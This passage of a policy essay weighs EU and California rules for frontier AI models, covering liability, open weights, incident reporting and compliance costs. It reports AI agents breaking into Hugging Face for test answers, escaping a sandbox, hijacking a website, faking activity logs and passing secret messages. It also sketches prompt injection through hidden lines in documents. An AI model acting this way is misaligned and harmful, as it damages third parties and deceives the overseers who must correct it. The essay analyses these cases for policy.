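The attack also affects Ng's estimate. He considered a rogue system very unlikely partly because leading models already knew that people wanted them to obey the law. That reason is less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into a company to get test answers, though this is very far from trying to destroy humanity. Even if a rogue system were certain, his other two figures would keep the risk at 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his estimate. But this assumes that the remaining steps are independent, and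 they may not be, since a system that can defeat its developer's security is also more likely to escape notice and gain dangerous access elsewhere.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says he thinks catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on existing laws for particular industries. He doubts that anybody could enforce a ban on self-improving AI without a clear definition, because the ban might cover an agent that merely improves a training program. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require an evaluation before a company uses an internal model to develop its successor, but he asks who would set the standard and decide whether the model had met it.

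### One model in three uses

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, sells access to it in Europe and California, and earns billions of dollars a year. A medical software company uses the model in a program that reads scans and notes and suggests a diagnosis. The American company also offers a public chatbot and runs an agent that helps its own staff with AI research.

The developer has the same basic duties whatever people do with the model. In the EU it must meet the duties for models with systemic risk, and in California it must follow SB 53 as a large developer. Other rules depend on the use:

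| Use | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Medical device law already requires an independent assessment for most diagnostic software. The AI Act's high-risk duties follow on 2 August 2028. | Federal law, enforced by the Food and Drug Administration, governs the device. State law requires clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a message about their health that no clinician reviewed. |
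| Public chatbot | The developer must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, and may not use harmful manipulation. | If the chatbot can act as a companion, its operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. |
| Internal research agent | No product rule applies. The developer must still assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's use. | No product rule applies. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. |

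The medical device is a strong case for product rules. If the program misses tumours in patients who were poorly represented in the training data, an assessment of the device can find the problem. SB 53 would not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk would normally exclude such injuries, along with most of the harms that the chatbot rules address.

Now suppose that the model obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A hidden line in a referral letter could change a diagnosis, a web page could make the chatbot reveal a user's data, and a file could make the research agent send the model's weights to a thief. The medical company can screen letters, but it cannot fix the model. In the EU, the developer has to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, and the Commission can ask the developer to fix the flaw if it creates a systemic risk.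 SB 53 gives the medical company no right to information about the model's capabilities and limits. A patient in California would have to rely on the device's safeguards, the federal regulator and the medical company's contract with the developer.

Only the rules for developers cover the research agent. The EU AI Act applies fairly clearly because the model is already on the market. If the agent ran on an unreleased successor, the developer could argue that the Act's research exemption applied. SB 53 would still cover the successor, but the state would learn little more than what the developer's summaries contained.

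### Tiers, shared responsibility and liability

Most governments that regulate frontier models also regulate particular uses, so they must decide which duties to apply to models and which to products. The EU has two tiers of duties for models and separate duties for risky products. This is complicated, and a company that builds and sells both a model and a product may have to describe the same test to several authorities. But a weakness in one set of rules does less damage when another set covers the same system.

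Ng would also use tiers, but based on the kind of application and how many people it reaches. He thinks a chatbot with 100 million users should meet stricter transparency rules than a research project with 100. Tiers based on reach work well for misinformation and emotional manipulation, and companies with many users can usually afford to comply. They fail for a model used only inside the company that built it, because it would reach almost nobody until it escaped.

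Another approach is to have one authority regulate development and others regulate use. In the United States, this has become a proposal to divide power between Congress and the states, but it also makes sense within a single government. The developer would answer for what it alone can find and fix, such as dangerous abilities and stolen weights, and the product's maker would answer for how well the product does its job. A research agent that a company builds and uses internally fits this scheme badly, because the company is developing AI and using it at the same time. Unless the law explicitly counts internal use as development, there may be nobody responsible for it.

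Laws on models also have to settle who is liable when one company adapts another's model. According to Brookings, a May 2024 version of SB 1047 let a developer alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. Legislators responded with a cost threshold, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts at more than $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one. The original developer kept some responsibility for cheap modifications, which worried companies that publish their models' weights.

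Liability would let companies choose their safeguards and make them pay if those safeguards fail. Legislators would not have to choose between model and product in advance, because a court can look at the whole chain and ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this principle, but admit that nobody yet understands well how to divide liability for misuse.

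New EU rules impose strict liability for some of these harms. They treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by the diagnostic program could sue its maker without proving negligence, and could also sue the model's developer if the model was a defective component. But only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under ordinary national law. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI company was at fault.

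Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. This removes a defense that would be especially useful to companies that make agents, but victims still have to prove that the company caused the harm and was legally responsible for it.

Liability works best for harms that are common enough for companies to insure against and small enough for them to pay for. A catastrophe that cost $500 billion would bankrupt most developers, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make them take the whole risk into account. Governments therefore need some rules that apply before such harms occur.

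### Models that nobody can recall

Because nobody can recall published weights, any rule for the developer of an open-weight model has to work before release.

Carnegie's summary shows that SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled, though critics often claimed it would make open release impossible. The bill's other duties were harder for open-weight developers to meet, particularly the duty to take reasonable protections against "unsafe post-training modifications", because anyone with the weights can modify the model. SB 53 contains no such duty and treats open and closed models alike.

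Open release has benefits, which Anderljung and colleagues also recognise. It lowers prices and lets researchers examine models they could not afford to train. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* adds an example from July's attack, when Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to defend itself after closed models failed to help. Ng, who runs the newsletter, favours open models, but the example is a good one because filters that block hacking questions can also block defenders, who may ask the same things as attackers.

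Anderljung and colleagues compare the most dangerous models to newly found security flaws. Researchers usually keep such flaws secret until the software's maker has had time to fix them, and developers could likewise hold back a model's weights until they can show that release is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and the internet. Research they took part in found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. Their question is the right one, but the cybersecurity finding dates from early 2024, so we can learn little from it about a model that can break into a company's network by itself.

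The dispute returned in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Eight days later, Nvidia's chief executive shared an industry letter supporting open weights. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* counts 25 companies and organisations among its signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, also names OpenAI. Willison (2026) points out that the letter defends distillation and that Anthropic did not sign it but published its own position three days later. Many signatories gain from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run them, while Anthropic sells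 access to closed models that compete with open ones.

Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that releasing the weights of a model at Kimi K3's level poses few risks, because it probably lacks the dangerous cyber abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicted that Chinese developers would reach a dangerous level within about six months, and that China's government would then have much the same reasons as the American one to restrict release. If so, a rule based on capability would allow most open models and block only the few whose release could do severe and lasting damage. The developer would test each model before release with its safeguards removed, because someone would soon remove them after release.

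Product rules remain useful when the developer is abroad. California cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, but it can regulate the local hospitals, banks and software companies that build on it, although criminals will ignore any rule about products. The Commission's guidelines go further and treat a company as the model's provider if it builds the model into a product for sale in the EU when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution. The company then takes on a developer's duties for a model it did not train and may not fully understand.

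## What have the laws changed so far, and at what cost?

The laws in force have made developers publish and file more documents. There is little evidence that they have changed how companies build and test models, and nobody has shown that they have lowered the risk of a catastrophe. It is early to expect such proof, because SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine model developers until August. The main drawback people fear is that developers will withhold their models from regulated markets. So far, this has had more to do with data protection law than with frontier AI laws.

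### What developers have published

The largest developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53, but the act gave these frameworks legal force, and companies have adjusted their documents in response. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for the act in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Keeping the two separate lets a company make additional public commitments that the state cannot fine it for breaking.

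The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, so outsiders can check them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes them as very difficult to find. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on dedicated pages that the researchers found largely by accident, and OpenAI's was in a general help page about the AI Act. If the 39 summaries assessed and the 20 missing were all the lab expected, about a third were missing a year after the duty began. Later that month, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries.

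Signatories of the code of practice send their Model Reports to the Commission's AI Office and usually do not have to publish them, so nobody outside the Commission can assess the safety work in the same way.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

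OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

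The clarification came late, since SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework and OpenAI could have amended the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the act, made this point and said that the original text did not look ambiguous to him. Autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", which supports the Midas Project's case, but also says that a user can steer it as it works, which is different from operating alone.

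The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework may protect the company less than it seems to. The act excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but makes no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company writes its own framework and can change it.

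The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, the office had announced no lawsuit or penalty over the model, so developers still do not know how strictly California will interpret their frameworks.

### Incident reports and penalties

California has not published how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Developers file these reports in confidence, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state Office of Emergency Services' web page for them. The first annual summary is due in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act.

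California did not require a report on the year's best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The companies could have reported these events voluntarily, but the public cannot find out whether they did. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

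Snow may have answered too quickly, because the act also has a category for models that deceive their developer. The briefing for the hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits that category from its description of the law. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages, so the deception now looks much easier to prove. The state would still have to show that the attack revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

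The legislature chose this high threshold. According to the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is defending his own work, but he is probably right, because that bill covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

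Even a compulsory report might have given the state very little information. Arnold and Llerena note that the three state laws require little more than the date and a short description. A report could leave out how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate some of this, but OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked.

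Neither California nor the Commission had announced a penalty against a frontier developer by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and South Korea has suspended its fines. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The investigation could lead to a penalty under SB 53 even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, because the company must also keep the commitments in its framework about the internal use of models.

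### Delayed releases in Europe

Opponents of regulation often warn that developers will release their models late, or not at all, where the rules are strict. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, is the best attempt so far to measure this. Its researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

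| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest delay for the model then ranked best | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

There were 68 cases of delay or non-release. This total apparently counts the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, particularly on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

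The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. They attribute the difference of four percentage points to stricter enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so these figures do not show that the Act caused the difference. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes.

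Press coverage has blurred the study's findings. Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act among the most commonly cited reasons for late releases. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, is closer to the findings, though the headline is more definite than ten months of data can justify.

The study has also not been through formal peer review. Its classification of causes depends on what companies chose to make public, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a major new model. Only one top-ranked model reached the EU late, and only users of its web version had to wait, because European developers could use the programming interface on the same day as Americans.

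Delays have become rarer. The researchers found no publicly released model that reached either market late in the first five months of 2026. They think American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. The study ends before August 2026, so the Commission's new powers could still make companies more cautious.

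### What compliance costs

No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53 or the Code of Practice. Opponents of SB 53 complained about the burden but did not quantify it. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, as saying that the act compels developers to spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's estimate of $600 billion covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show the cost of SB 53 itself.

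The cost is probably modest for the companies that carry the full duties. If a developer employed 20 people solely on compliance, at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The real number of staff may be quite different, and this rough estimate leaves out the time of engineers who run tests. However, much of the testing would happen without the law, since these companies ran similar tests before 2026.

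If compliance costs $10 million a year, as in the calculation above, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, the fine alone gives a company little reason to comply. The rest of the incentive has to come from its reputation, its customers and the risk of lawsuits.

OpenAI's position suggests that it can bear the cost. In an August 2025 letter, it warned Newsom about the expense of fragmented regulation. A year later it asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* describes this as a reversal on a law that OpenAI had opposed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that the 2025 letter never mentioned SB 53, so "a change of emphasis" is a safer description.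 OpenAI also has something to gain, because its competitors would have to pay for the same monitoring. The amendments quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require developers to watch for serious incidents, but do not mention reporting them to the state.

### Have the laws changed conduct or lowered risk?

Companies changed their conduct in 2026, but mostly in response to the incidents. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The review found the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), also records that Anthropic stopped the tests, informed the organisations and brought in an outside group.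 On the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report the attack, so the act did not prompt this review. The episode is still a good argument for wider reporting rules, since one company's disclosure led another to find breaches it had missed.

OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 may have contributed, because the company would have risked a penalty by ignoring the limits in its own framework. But OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing security failure, which would have been enough reason to pause the work.

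However, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, KQED reports. The institute is a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year and campaigns for stricter rules. California's law does not forbid companies from weakening or dropping such promises, and it may even slightly encourage this, since a company can now be fined for breaking a promise still in its framework.

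The claim that the laws have lowered risk has the least support. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one doesn't show that the laws work, and the escapes of 2026 happened while SB 53 and the EU's duties applied. The laws may still have helped, because models became much more capable during the year, and without the laws there might have been more escapes or worse ones. To find out, researchers would need to know how often models get past their controls, including when nobody is hurt, and how that rate changes as companies adopt new safeguards. Neither California nor the EU publishes these figures.

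Singer, Ziosi and colleagues would judge SB 53 by a more modest standard. They think the act is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and they expect California to need better information about serious incidents. This is a fairer test for such a new law, but the act has not done well on it either. Most of what the public learned about the escapes came from the companies, Hugging Face, journalists and investigators OpenAI had invited in. Several people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which the act regulates, or the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer it.

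California's government has accepted that the act needs improvement. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to expand incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", place outside evaluators in AI companies, have independent bodies verify safety frameworks and require a way to shut models down. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier, contained some of these measures. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that the state published its recommendations on 18 November. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, but the legislature would have to turn them into law.
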